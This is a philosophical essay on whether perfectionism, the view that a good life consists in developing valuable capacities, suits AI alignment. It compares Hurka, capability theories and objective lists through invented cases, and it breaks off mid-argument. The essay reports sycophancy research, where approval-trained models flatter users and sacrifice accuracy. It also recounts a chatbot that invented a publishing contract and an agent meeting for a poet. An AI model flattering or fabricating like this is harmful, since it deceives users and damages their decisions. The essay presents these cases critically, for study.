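# Perfectionism as an alignment target for AI, and how it fails

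## What perfectionism is and why it is proposed for AI

Perfectionism, in philosophy, is the view that a good human life consists in developing and exercising human capacities, or in having objective goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. It is unrelated to the everyday sense of the word, fussiness about detail. *Perfectionism* (Hurka, 2021) traces the view to Plato and Aristotle and lists the goods its defenders have usually emphasized: knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and the achievement of difficult goals.

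Perfectionism matters for AI because developers have to decide what their systems are for. Most developers train AI largely on what people ask for and approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that do them little good. Some researchers would rather have AI support human flourishing, which broadly means a life going well. Perfectionism is one of several accounts of flourishing, and the one that would most plainly lead an AI to try to make people more capable, even if that left them somewhat less pleased.

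### Pleasure, wishes and abilities

Perfectionism has two main rivals. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want under suitable conditions. Perfectionists reject both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), they think that desiring a thing does not make it good, and that a good thing need not be a pleasant state of mind or lead to one. They can still count some pleasant experiences among the goods.

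Suppose Ana, who is thirty, has an exceptional gift for mathematics but finds it a slog. Her greatest pleasure is an undemanding evening with a phone game, and since childhood she has wanted to run her uncle's small hotel. A hedonist would recommend an easy job that leaves her evenings free. A desire theorist would recommend the hotel, even if the work turned out to tire her. A perfectionist would probably recommend mathematics, where she could exercise her abilities at the highest level, though one who prized practical judgement or friendship might recommend the hotel. The three theories usually lead to the same advice, because people tend to like and want what they are good at. They lead to different advice only in cases like Ana's, but an AI that advises very many people will encounter many such cases.

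The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the usual objection to hedonism with a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels a little dull pleasure for as long as one likes. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be better, but many people say that no oyster life would be, however long. Perfectionists can explain this by saying that the oyster has no capacities worth exercising. But they face their own objection, which is that it seems odd to tell Ana that something benefits her when she neither wants it nor enjoys it.

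### Where the goods come from, and whom they benefit

Perfectionists disagree about how to decide what belongs on the list of goods. Human-nature perfectionists derive the list from capacities central to being human. For them, reasoning is good because the capacity to reason is part of what we are. Objective-goods perfectionists name the goods directly and make no claim about human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism points out that both views need further explanation. Human-nature perfectionists need an account of human nature that gives believable results, and objective-goods perfectionists need to explain why friendship is on the list and something else isn't.

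The boundaries between perfectionism and other theories of what is good for people are less clear than this suggests. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, thinks appeals to human nature face such serious problems that perfectionists should drop them and speak only of valuable capacities, which need not be unique to humans or common to all of them. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, keeps the idea of fulfilling one's nature but uses it to explain why pleasure, satisfied desire or the items on an objective list are good for people, so perfectionism no longer competes with the other theories. Readers of work on AI therefore have to check which version an author means.

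Non-humanistic perfectionists also hold that some excellences, such as great art or science, have value apart from any effect on human lives. This matters in practice for an AI, because if great mathematics is valuable in itself, an AI could produce it alone and leave Ana playing her phone game.

A more developed life also may not be better *for the person living it*. Well-being is what is good for someone. An excellent life is a broader notion, since it may require her to sacrifice some of her own well-being for other people or other goods. In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Haybron (2007) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, in which a talented but miserable philosopher quits the profession and becomes much happier in a laid-back life that makes far less use of his abilities. He seems better off, though his life shows less excellence. An Aristotelian can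 reply that real excellence includes taking pleasure in what one does, so the miserable philosopher never had it. Haybron answers that the example only requires the man to have been more excellent before he quit than after, and that it would be silly to say that someone who washes a leper out of compassion, without enjoying it, shows no virtue. An Aristotelian can also reply that the man chose badly in taking up work so ill-suited to his nature, but this does not persuade Haybron either.

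The example is a strong objection to perfectionism as a theory of well-being, but it hardly weakens perfectionism as a theory of excellent lives. Haybron notes that Hurka himself rejects the well-being reading of his view. But a developer who adopts this version of perfectionism needs some justification other than the philosopher's benefit if the AI urges him back to his desk.

### From Aristotle to Hurka

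Aristotle argued that the human good is a life of acting well in accordance with reason, because reasoning is the characteristic work of a human being. Aquinas, Spinoza and Marx each developed versions of this idea. John Stuart Mill is harder to classify. He professed hedonism, but he ranked pleasures by quality as well as by intensity and duration, and critics have long objected that this ranking abandons hedonism. His discussion of individuality in *On Liberty* also emphasizes self-development. The English philosopher T. H. Green held that the good of others is a large part of one's own good, so perfecting oneself and helping others do not deeply conflict. Philosophers associate Nietzsche with the harshest version of perfectionism, in which only the excellence of the greatest individuals counts.

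Hurka's 1993 book *Perfectionism* is the standard modern statement of the view. In *five questions about normative ethics* (2014), Hurka recalls wanting to defend it with the methods of analytic philosophy. Perfectionism in his broad sense promotes ideal states such as knowledge and achievement, alongside pleasure or instead of it. Perfectionism in his narrow sense also grounds these states in human nature. The book defends the narrow version, and the critical notice *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (2010) summarises its basic moral principle as promoting the greatest development of human nature in everyone, at all times. Hurka wrote this for human beings, who can do rather little about the perfection of strangers, but an AI that talks daily with a large part of the world's population can do more.

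### Alignment targets and the trouble with preferences

An alignment target is whatever an AI's designers want it to promote or respect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel considers six candidates, most of which fix a fault in the previous one.

An AI could follow *instructions*, but taken literally these lead to outcomes like that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow the *intentions* behind them, but people intend foolish and harmful things. It could follow *revealed preferences*, the ones a person's behaviour shows. There is plenty of behaviour to learn from, but people act from ignorance and addiction, some want to control how others live, and people who have been deprived learn to want less. *Informed preferences*, what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts,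 remove factual mistakes but not bad aims, since someone could have all the facts and still devote her life to counting blades of grass.

Gabriel next considers a person's *interest or well-being*, understood in objective terms such as health, education, autonomy, relationships, and the exercise of core capabilities. Perfectionism enters the discussion here. Gabriel likes this option because an AI aimed at people's real interests would not help them harm themselves, but he thinks it is incomplete. Stealing may be in a person's interest, and an account of interests doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's. He therefore ends with *values*, meaning moral principles, and wants to find fair ones that people with different moral beliefs could endorse.

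Preferences still dominate in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare answers, a program learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers train the AI to score well on the prediction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of human choice that usually lies behind such methods:

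P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c grows with the utility U that she expects from it. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches always choosing the best. If six out of ten raters pick a flattering answer over an accurate one, the ratio of the probabilities is 1.5, so with β set to 1 the model assigns the flattering answer about 0.4 more utility (the natural logarithm of 1.5). The formula allows for random mistakes, but it treats a consistent weakness for praise as something people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this because people depart from their own best choices systematically, not only at random.

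Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) say in *Positive Alignment* that people might have such weaknesses when they use AI, preferring flattery to truth, quick answers to true understanding, and engaging conversation to insight. The evidence on flattery is fairly good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers, which flatter users or side with them, about 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it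 gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same systems. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline without special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then used the personas, about half to discuss policy questions and the rest to get comments on emails they had written. Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they rated the sycophantic personas no higher than the baseline. The objective persona's instructions changed its manner as well as its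 accuracy, so participants may have disliked its manner.

Some evidence suggests that flattery may not harm people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model made choices more accurate on average when a correct answer existed, and found little sign that users' own selection of models makes the problem worse. Approval is still a biased guide to truthfulness, but the harm to people's judgement is in dispute.

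None of this has much to do with the complaint about quick answers, which is the most distinctively perfectionist one. Suppose Ana pastes a math problem into an assistant and gets the right solution. She is pleased, has what she wanted, and has made no mistake. Only someone who cares about Ana's own ability to do math will see that she may have lost something.

Even if preferences are a bad alignment target, it takes a further argument about what is good to show that excellence is the right one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but people who share that view propose quite different remedies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have all stakeholders negotiate those standards. A hedonist can also object to flattery, if it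 makes people unhappy later.

### Positive alignment

A May 2026 paper by Ruben Laukkonen, Seb Krier and fourteen co-authors makes the fullest recent case for aiming AI at flourishing. Laukkonen is at Oxford, Krier is at Google DeepMind, and their co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define positive alignment as building AI that stays safe and cooperative and also actively supports the flourishing of people and the natural world. They want this support to be pluralistic, sensitive to context, "user-authored" (people set their own goals) and polycentric (oversight has many centres).

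They contrast this with "negative alignment", their term for preventing harm, which they think is necessary but incomplete. A system can satisfy every safety rule and still be mediocre for its users, much as a doctor who only prevented disease would miss part of the job. They also suggest that an AI drawn towards good behaviour might avoid faults such as sycophancy without a separate fix for each. This is a hypothesis about AI, which they support by analogy with positive psychology, which has reduced psychiatric symptoms in some studies.

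Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of flourishing into four families: hedonic, "conative" (desire satisfaction), objective list and perfectionist. They describe perfectionist theories in terms of virtue and the excellent exercise of characteristic human capacities, such as courage, compassion and practical wisdom. Many objective list theories are also perfectionist in Hurka's broad sense.

They decline to choose a family, mainly because the four reinforce one another. Virtues help a person reach worthwhile goals, reaching them satisfies her, and satisfaction makes her happy. They add that philosophers have argued for some 2,500 years without agreeing, that autonomy and duty mean different things in different societies, and that a system trained on one measurable stand-in for well-being may distort well-being itself. They also worry about paternalism, or steering people for their own good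 without their agreement.

The main reason holds when the goods favor the same choice. Ana's gift, wish and pleasure favor different choices, so it doesn't help her assistant decide what to tell her. Laukkonen and colleagues would let Ana decide, and they distinguish guidance she has consented to from goals that someone else sets for her. This is attractive, but it makes her considered wishes decisive, which brings back much of the preference view they set out to improve on. They could fairly reply that a person's long-term goals are a much better guide than her clicks.

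### Perfectionist elements in other proposals

Few authors propose pure perfectionism as an alignment target. Perfectionist elements, on the other hand, are common.

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, come closest to the pure view. They base flourishing on the human capacities for reason, sociability and communication, and they deny that satisfying preferences is an ultimate value. But they also give weight to moral duties, democracy and free choice. They want AI systems to be "intelligent tools" that extend valuable human work without replacing it, so that people use AI to perfect themselves.

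Others draw on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) models the benefits of AI around each person's claim to function above a threshold in distinct areas of life. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) stresses the ability to make choices that matter, and appeals to Nussbaum's ten central capabilities as the minimum that human dignity requires. It also excludes capabilities that work against flourishing, such as the capability to become a hitman. Both proposals rest on a partly objective idea of the good, but they concern a decent minimum, well short of excellence.

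AI companies' documents contain something similar. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a December 2025 update of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which directed models to love humanity and be curious and warm. They also cite the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which emphasizes honesty, care and open-mindedness. On their reading, both documents describe a character for the model as well as restrictions on it. However, curiosity and warmth are excellences of the model, and an AI that has them could still leave its users no more capable than before.

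### A draft clause

A perfectionist target for the users themselves would have to look different. A plain version, close to Hurka's formula of developing human nature to a high degree, might read:

> Help each person develop and exercise their capacities to a high degree.

Most parents and teachers would agree with this, but it already excludes some things. It concerns people, so a great theorem that improves nobody's life doesn't count. It covers capacities, so goods such as friendship count only so far as they exercise one. It also leaves open whether developing her gift would make Ana better off or would only make her life more excellent.

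The clause also leaves other questions open. Ana has capacities for mathematics, running a hotel, playing phone games and telling convincing lies, and the clause covers all four. If she can spend ten years on mathematics or on the hotel but not both, the clause gives no way to rank them, and perhaps no ranking exists. "Each person" doesn't settle whether an hour of tutoring should go to Ana or to a beginner. "A high degree" could mean a level at which the AI may stop, or the highest level Ana can reach. "Help" might cover explaining a proof, withholding the solution until she has tried, or nagging her every evening about the phone game.

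Somebody also has to interpret these words, and it matters a great deal whether that is Ana, the company that trained the AI, or a government. Whoever interprets them will also want to know whether the clause is working, and for that they need a measure of what Ana can do, preferably one on which the AI cannot raise her score by doing her mathematics for her.

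## Choosing which capacities and goods count

The draft clause covers Ana's knack for lying as well as her gift for mathematics, so before an AI could follow it, someone would have to say which capacities are worth developing. A human-nature perfectionist would choose them using a theory of what human beings are, while an objective-goods perfectionist would list what is good directly. The human-nature version is more ambitious, and it would suit a developer well if it worked, because the developer could point to facts about people instead of a list someone at the company made up.

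### Hurka's account of human nature

Hurka's 1993 book contains the most careful attempt. Von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success*, follows the philosopher Dale Dorsey in dividing theories of this kind into three parts:

- a principle, that developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature is good for a human being;
- an account of which capacities are central;
- an account of what counts as developing and exercising them.

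If perfectionism is to derive the good from human nature, facts have to determine both which capacities and which goods count. A perfectionist who identifies the central capacities by asking which ones are good to exercise has already assumed a view of the good that the theory was supposed to derive.

Hurka rejects selecting capacities by whether they distinguish humans from everything else, and Gilabert gives two examples that show why. If we discovered beings on a distant planet who reason as well as we do, reasoning would no longer distinguish us, but nobody would conclude that it had stopped being good for us. Humans may also be the only animals that deliberately torment one another psychologically, but that gives us no reason to develop this capacity.

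Hurka turns instead to *essential* properties, which he defines, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, as properties that a human being could not lack and still be human. Many of these are trivial. Every human being is necessarily identical to herself, for example, and can block the sun from someone else's view. Hurka therefore also requires that the properties depend on humans' being living things. This excludes both examples, because a stone is also identical to itself and casts a shadow.

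To find out what is left, Hurka looks to the best explanations of what humans are and do. Biology explains the human body as a set of living systems, so he includes physical capacities, which people exercise most fully in health and athletics. Explanations of human action refer to people's beliefs and intentions, which can be far more complex than those of other animals. He therefore also includes theoretical rationality, the capacity to form beliefs on evidence, and practical rationality, the capacity to form intentions and carry them out.

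On his account, someone exercises theoretical rationality to a high degree by having many true and justified beliefs that connect in complex ways, which roughly amounts to knowing a great deal. He treats achievement as the parallel good for practical rationality.

Mathematics does very well by this standard because a good theorem connects many beliefs. Running the hotel also does well, because a manager has to keep staff, suppliers, guests and money in order for years, but the phone game does badly. Lying is a harder case, because a long fraud can take as much planning as running a hotel, and Hurka rejects the traditional idea that perfecting oneself necessarily includes treating other people morally. Hurka (2014), in *On Normative Ethics*, points out that rationality can be exercised in malicious acts as much as in benevolent ones, unless one builds moral principles into it. An AI with this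 target would therefore need a separate rule against helping Ana get better at fraud.

### Worthless capacities and circular arguments

The best-known objection to human-nature perfectionism is that human nature includes capacities not worth developing. Bernard Williams observed that humans also light fires and have sex without regard to season. Hurka can answer that neither is essential to being human. The capacity to suffer hypothermia is harder for him to exclude, because every human body has it and no stone does, so it seems to meet both of his conditions. Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, expects a sound theory to exclude it, because hypothermia kills people and so conflicts with their other capacities. That seems right about hypothermia, but it doesn't help with digestion, which doesn't conflict with other capacities. Bradford regards digestion as valuable only as a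 means. Most people would agree, but it is hard to see what biological fact distinguishes digestion from reasoning in this way.

Perfectionists can respond by narrowing their account of human nature, but then they leave out too much. *Prudential perfectionism* takes an example from P. G. Wodehouse, in which the idle Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon seems to do Wooster some good, though he exercises none of the capacities that perfectionists prize. If they widen the account to include it, they risk counting capacities such as making fires and digesting food again. They need an account that is narrower than the usual ones in some respects and wider in others. One may exist, but nobody has produced one that satisfies the critics.

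According to von Kriegstein, Dorsey argues in *Three arguments for perfectionism* (2010) that we would not revise our considered judgements about a good life even if biologists and philosophers established beyond doubt that digestion is central to human nature and reasoning is not. We would conclude that the finding was about the wrong thing. But if perfectionists will adjust their account of human nature until it yields a list they like, the list is no evidence for the theory. Philip Kitcher's "Essence and Perfection" (1999) makes a related case against Hurka and also questions whether all humans have the properties that Hurka calls essential.

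Perfectionists have several replies. Von Kriegstein thinks the objection doesn't defeat Hurka's own procedure, because Hurka begins his book by arguing directly that developing human nature is an attractive ideal, and only then works out what it involves. People who find the ideal attractive have a reason to refine it when it gives odd results. Bradford adds that the failure of one account of human nature doesn't refute the general idea, though the failure of every account would.

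Gilabert replies to the circularity objection with a medical analogy. A doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, and the disease explains the symptoms, without any circularity. Similarly, judgements about good lives can be *evidence* of which capacities matter, while the capacities *explain* why the lives are good. This reply seems free of any fallacy, but it gives up what a developer would have wanted from human nature, which is a way to find the list without first making value judgements. Gilabert accepts this and drops human nature altogether. On his view, reasoning is worth developing because it is a valuable capacity and the person has it, whether or not it is also part of the human essence.

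Von Kriegstein's further objection concerns the goods that perfectionists thought were safest. Suppose Ana spends five years building a theory on a published result that every expert trusts, and the result turns out to be false. She has exercised her theoretical rationality as well as anyone could, but she doesn't have the knowledge she was after. If only the exercise of capacities counts, her five years were as good as those of a luckier colleague. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should probably accept this, even though most people believe that knowledge is better than blameless error and achievement better than blameless failure. The implication is more serious for an AI, because one that promoted only the exercise of capacities would have no reason, as far as Ana's own good was concerned, to warn her about the false result.

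Hurka has moved away from basing perfectionism on human nature since 1993. He still finds the idea appealing, but he is less confident that the best explanations of human behaviour pick out all and only the properties worth developing. He now thinks it is better to value knowledge and achievement on their own.

In 2026 a writer in the natural-law tradition of Aquinas proposed aligning AI with human nature. The writer argues that preferences are unstable and often bad for the people who have them, and that improving them takes a standard that preferences can't supply. On this view, human nature supplies that standard. A heart that fails to circulate blood is defective whatever anyone prefers, and in the same way we can discover through biology, psychology and the social sciences what humans need, including health, social bonds, meaningful work and room to direct their own lives. The writer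 wants AI to understand what is good for people and act on it, rather than maximise a score that developers build from these needs.

One critic of the proposal objected that organs and organisms rarely have a single function, and that human culture would be poorer if everyone's mind met the same norm. The writer answered that human nature allows for a great deal of variation. This is fair, but it doesn't answer Dorsey's objection. The list of needs is sensible, but the comparison with the heart doesn't establish it, because the sciences also describe how humans deceive and dominate one another. Someone has to decide that those capacities don't belong on the list with friendship and learning.

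### Why pain is bad

Pain poses a different problem for perfectionism. Fletcher's *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* begins with the simplest perfectionist account of pleasure, on which a massage is good for Ana because it exercises her capacity to feel. A toothache exercises that capacity just as much, so the account implies that a toothache is good for her too.

Richard Kraut, who holds a view close to Hurka's, suggests that the sensory system of a person in pain is disordered. This fits phantom limb pain, which people feel in a leg they no longer have, but not an ordinary toothache, in which the nerves are working as they should. Fletcher adds that two leg pains that feel alike are equally bad, even if only one comes from faulty nerves. Kraut could say that a sensory system is disordered whenever it makes someone's life go worse, but that would be circular, because the disorder is supposed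 to explain why pain is bad.

In later work, Bradford argues that the failure is in practical reason. Nearly everyone has a standing aim of feeling good, so a person in pain is failing at something she is trying to do. Bradford calls this "malfillment", in which a capacity operates but produces the wrong result. Fletcher calls this the most sophisticated perfectionist account and agrees that it gives the right result for toothaches and phantom limbs. It also implies that pain is good for an ascetic who aims to feel bad, which is strange, but Fletcher gives this case little weight because such a person is so unusual. Creatures that feel pain but have no general aim of feeling good are a bigger problem for the account. Newborn babies are probably among them, and colic is still bad for them.

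A developer can avoid this problem by adding pain relief to the target as a separate item. Bradford would object that perfectionism then loses its main attraction, its single explanation of everything good and bad, but a developer has much less reason than a philosopher to mind that. Leaving pain out would be worse, because an AI aimed only at capacities would have reason to help with Ana's toothache only if the pain kept her from working.

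### Valuers instead of humans

*Prudential perfectionism* proposes keeping the structure of perfectionism but changing the kind of being whose nature counts. It imagines a world in which Neanderthals survived and live among humans as neighbours and friends, with the same intelligence and language. A strict human-nature perfectionist would have to say that what is good for a Neanderthal differs fundamentally from what is good for the human next door, which is absurd. Every person also belongs to many kinds. A nomad is both a human being and a nomad, and the perfectionist needs an argument to show that her good depends on one of these and not the other.

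The proposed replacement is *valuer*, meaning a being that cares about things for its own sake. A valuer's good is to develop and exercise that capacity excellently. This requires that her values fit together, that they are appropriate if there are facts about what is appropriate (valuing the torture of children would fail this condition), and that the things she values come about. Wooster values his afternoon, so it is good for him. Farming is a typically human capacity, but it doesn't benefit a person who doesn't care about it.

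This handles the worthless capacities well, and it is much easier to see why someone's good would depend on what she cares about than why it would depend on her species. It also brings the theory close to the desire theories that perfectionists reject. The paper's defence is that valuing something is more than wanting it, and that some things are not fit to value. Still, if Ana values the hotel and is indifferent to mathematics, the hotel is what is good for her, and her gift has little bearing on that.

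In the paper's example, someone values hearing Beethoven's Ninth and doesn't mind how, so his good is the same whether he buys a concert ticket or his spouse puts on the record. By the same reasoning, if Ana values having a proof and doesn't mind who finds it, an AI that hands her the proof has done all it could for her. Perfectionism then loses its objection to quick answers, which was its main advantage over other alignment targets.

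Bradford thinks a perfectionist can respect preferences without going so far. In Bradford's example, Ronald could be a physicist but would rather be a farmer. His preference, or the pleasure he would take in farming, gives him a reason to farm, and acting for good reasons is itself an exercise of practical rationality. An AI could recommend the hotel to Ana on the same grounds. It would have to judge how much this one exercise of reason weighs against a lifetime of mathematics, and Bradford's argument doesn't supply a number.

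### What justifies a list

Objective-goods perfectionists avoid most of these difficulties. They can include pleasure and the absence of pain on their list of goods and say that pain is bad because of how it feels. They can value knowledge itself, not just careful thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names John Finnis, James Griffin and Richard Arneson as examples, though the three have quite different views about what qualifies something for the list.

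Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion as basic goods. He holds that these are self-evidently good to anyone who understands them, and doesn't infer them from a theory of human nature. He still defends the value of knowledge by arguing that anyone who seriously claims truth isn't worth having must think it worth getting that question right. But this shows only that anyone making a serious argument cares about the truth, and there is no similar argument for play or religion.

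Griffin's list in *Well-Being* (1986) contains accomplishment, the conditions of living as an agent (including autonomy), understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships. He derives it from what people desire when they properly appreciate what they are desiring. This justifies each entry better than self-evidence would, but it also makes the list look like a summary of informed preferences. John Rawls's example of a person who knows all the facts and still spends a lifetime counting blades of grass would be a problem for Griffin, unless "properly appreciate" already rules such a person out.

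Arneson relies more on judgements about cases. He thinks a good theory should count "cheap thrills", easy pleasures that develop no talent, as goods. Human-nature perfectionists struggle to do this. On his view, Ana's phone game does have some value, though perhaps not much.

These lists can look arbitrary if nothing deeper supports them. Hurka now defends working without a deeper foundation. His "structural" approach connects everyday judgements through more general principles that are appealing in themselves. His best example is the principle that if something is good, loving it for itself is also good. So if another person's pleasure is good, benevolence is a virtue, and if knowledge is good, so is curiosity. This one principle accounts for many entries, and a developer could use it to decide cases the list doesn't mention. Hurka admits that this kind of explanation won't persuade people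 who reject the judgements it starts from.

A list therefore has a practical advantage over a theory of human nature because its assumptions are easier to see. A user who thinks that religion doesn't belong on Finnis's list can see it there and object, while someone who objects to Hurka's results first has to dispute his account of essential properties. No list can settle whose objections should count, since that is a political question.

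### Opportunities and their use

The capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum makes some of this disagreement less pressing. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* explains the approach's central distinction between functionings and capabilities. *Functionings* are the things a person does and is, such as being well fed or taking part in politics. A *capability* is the real ability to achieve a functioning or decline it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the one who fasts has the capability to be well fed. Ana has the capability to become a mathematician if a university would take her and she could afford to go. Nobody has failed her if she has that capability and chooses the hotel instead.

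An AI following this approach would open up possibilities for Ana and let her choose among them, but its designers would still need to know which possibilities matter. Nussbaum offers a provisional list and invites other cultures and disciplines to revise it. Sen refuses to fix a list and leaves the choice to public reasoning about what people have reason to value. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that even this procedure depends on perfectionist assumptions. It probably can't avoid them entirely, because a person can value something and be wrong about having reason to.

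It is also hard to know where a list of capabilities should end. If a person's idea of a good life involves skiing, defenders of the list have to explain why nobody owes her a lift pass. The political philosopher Rutger Claassen solves this by reducing the list to one central capability, "navigational agency", the ability to choose which social practices to join or leave and to settle conflicts between them for oneself. The Liberal Currents essay objects that this leaves out too much. Members of a disadvantaged group might all have navigational agency and still be poorer and less healthy than everyone else, and animals would be excluded from political consideration altogether.

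*Beneficent Intelligence*, by London and Heidari, applies the capability approach to AI. They want AI systems to improve people's ability to advance their life plans and well-being while upholding their basic rights. They set two conditions that an AI's dealings with the people it affects must meet to be permissible, and two more that are together enough for the AI to confer a meaningful benefit. They contrast this ideal with failures such as unjustified paternalism, deception, exploitation and domination. Their account is useful to developers because it takes the life plan from the person rather than from a theory of excellence, and because it shows that an AI can fail someone even while making her more capable.

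Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that people often have no settled life plan for the AI to advance, and that the AI may help to form the plan it then serves. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time and showed them to a chatbot. Over some months it praised them, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet the agent. It had invented all of this. He took the train to the company's office with more than five hundred pages of printed chats. By the time he was waiting for the agent, the chatbot could have been described as advancing his life plan. Ji wants AI to protect people's ability to form and revise their aims as well as to pursue them, and a target that took each person's plan as given would protect only the ability to pursue it.

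### A contented man and a disabled woman

The differences between these versions are easiest to see in people who fit none of them well. Tom is fifty, sorts parcels, and spends most evenings watching football with two old friends. He is content and has no ambitions. Ruth has a severe cognitive disability. She doesn't speak or make plans, but she knows the people who look after her, laughs when they play music, and hates loud rooms. Tom might ask an AI for the football results, and Ruth's carers might use one to plan her week.

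An AI using Hurka's 1993 account would infer that Tom's life is falling well short, because he forms few complex beliefs and pursues few complex goals. His contentment would not change that assessment. Some perfectionists are less demanding of people who have already done a lot. Antti Kauppinen suggests that people may exercise different capacities at different stages of life, or that human lives have a natural rhythm of work and rest, so a retired diplomat can do well by taking it easy. This does little to improve the assessment of Tom's life, since he has nothing to retire from.

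If being a valuer is what matters, Tom is doing very well. He values his friends and his football, there is nothing wrong with valuing them, and he has them. The AI should give him the football results and do nothing more. On Griffin's list, he has enjoyment and close relationships but is short of accomplishment and understanding, so an AI might occasionally mention an evening class. A capability theorist would ask whether he could take the class, and also whether he has ever had reason to think that people like him take classes, because culture and upbringing affect what people can imagine doing. On this view, if he knows about the class and could afford it but would rather watch football, the AI has nothing left to fix.

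The capability answer seems the best of these for Tom. It explains why one might worry about his lack of ambition without implying that anything is wrong with his life.

Ruth's case is more serious, and it is the one Hurka's account handles worst. He counts rationality among the essential properties that no human being could lack, but Kitcher's article pointed to people who lack it. According to Gilabert, Hurka answers that further moral norms can cover such "almost-human" individuals because of the features they share with everyone else. Gilabert says the label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth". It would also be dangerous in an AI's instructions. The draft clause applies to "each person", and an AI that took its idea of a person from Hurka's account of human nature might conclude that the clause didn't cover Ruth, or covered her only as a concession.

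The refinement in *Prudential perfectionism* doesn't clearly help Ruth either. She might count as a valuer, since she seems to care about music and the people around her. But the paper says that infants and cognitively impaired people who can't form evaluative attitudes belong to another category, with a good of its own that philosophers have yet to work out. That may be reasonable as philosophy, but if Ruth is in that category, an AI planning her week would have no account of her good to work from.

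Lists do better, because friendship, enjoyment and perhaps aesthetic experience are open to her regardless of how well she can reason. Practical reasonableness and accomplishment mostly are not, so an AI that added up the goods she has would get a low total, but it shouldn't conclude that there is little point in helping her.

The capability approach fits Ruth's case poorly because it leaves people to decide how to use their opportunities, and she can't choose among most of the opportunities she might be offered. Someone has to choose for her, so what she actually does and feels matters more than what she could do. Nussbaum's version has room for this, since she holds that even animals, whose capabilities are more limited than ours, have a dignity of their own. Claassen's version has much less room for it. The objection about animals seems to apply to anyone who can't decide for herself to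 move between social practices.

Gilabert's proposal fits Ruth best. He lists valuable capacities, such as self-determination, theoretical knowledge, empathy, cooperation and the capacity to feel, and holds that having at least one is enough to give a person dignity and a good of her own. What is good for her depends on which ones she has. For Ruth that would mean more music, quieter rooms and time with people she knows. An AI could help her carers notice what she responds to, and it would have no reason to compare her with Ana.

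A revised clause could combine Gilabert's list of alternatives with the goods that a theory of capacities leaves out:

> Help each person develop and exercise their valuable capacities, and enjoy goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom from pain, to a high degree.

This covers Ruth, and it keeps the AI from training Ana to lie, provided that "valuable" excludes lying. It also lets the AI treat a toothache as bad in itself. But Hurka wanted human nature to determine what counts, and now the word "valuable" has to do that, though facts about human beings don't settle what it covers. The developer has to write a list and defend each entry, and the longer the list, the more often its entries will conflict.

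## Choosing between excellences that cannot be ranked

Daniel is twenty-four, plays the cello, and has an offer from a touring orchestra. If he accepts, he will play at a level few people reach, but he will be away most of the year and will probably lose touch with most of his friends. If he stays home, he can teach the cello and see his friends every week. Under the revised clause, an AI should help him with both music and friendship, but he can't have a great deal of both.

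Many philosophers think that some pairs of options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. If the lives Daniel is choosing between are incommensurable, an AI that recommends one as the better life is telling him something false, however good its information.

### The small-improvement test

Standard theories of rational choice assume *completeness*: for any two options A and B, either A is better than B, or B is better than A, or they are equally good. The usual argument against completeness is the small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the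 musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, gives the general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, an improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, since otherwise A+ would be better than B as well.

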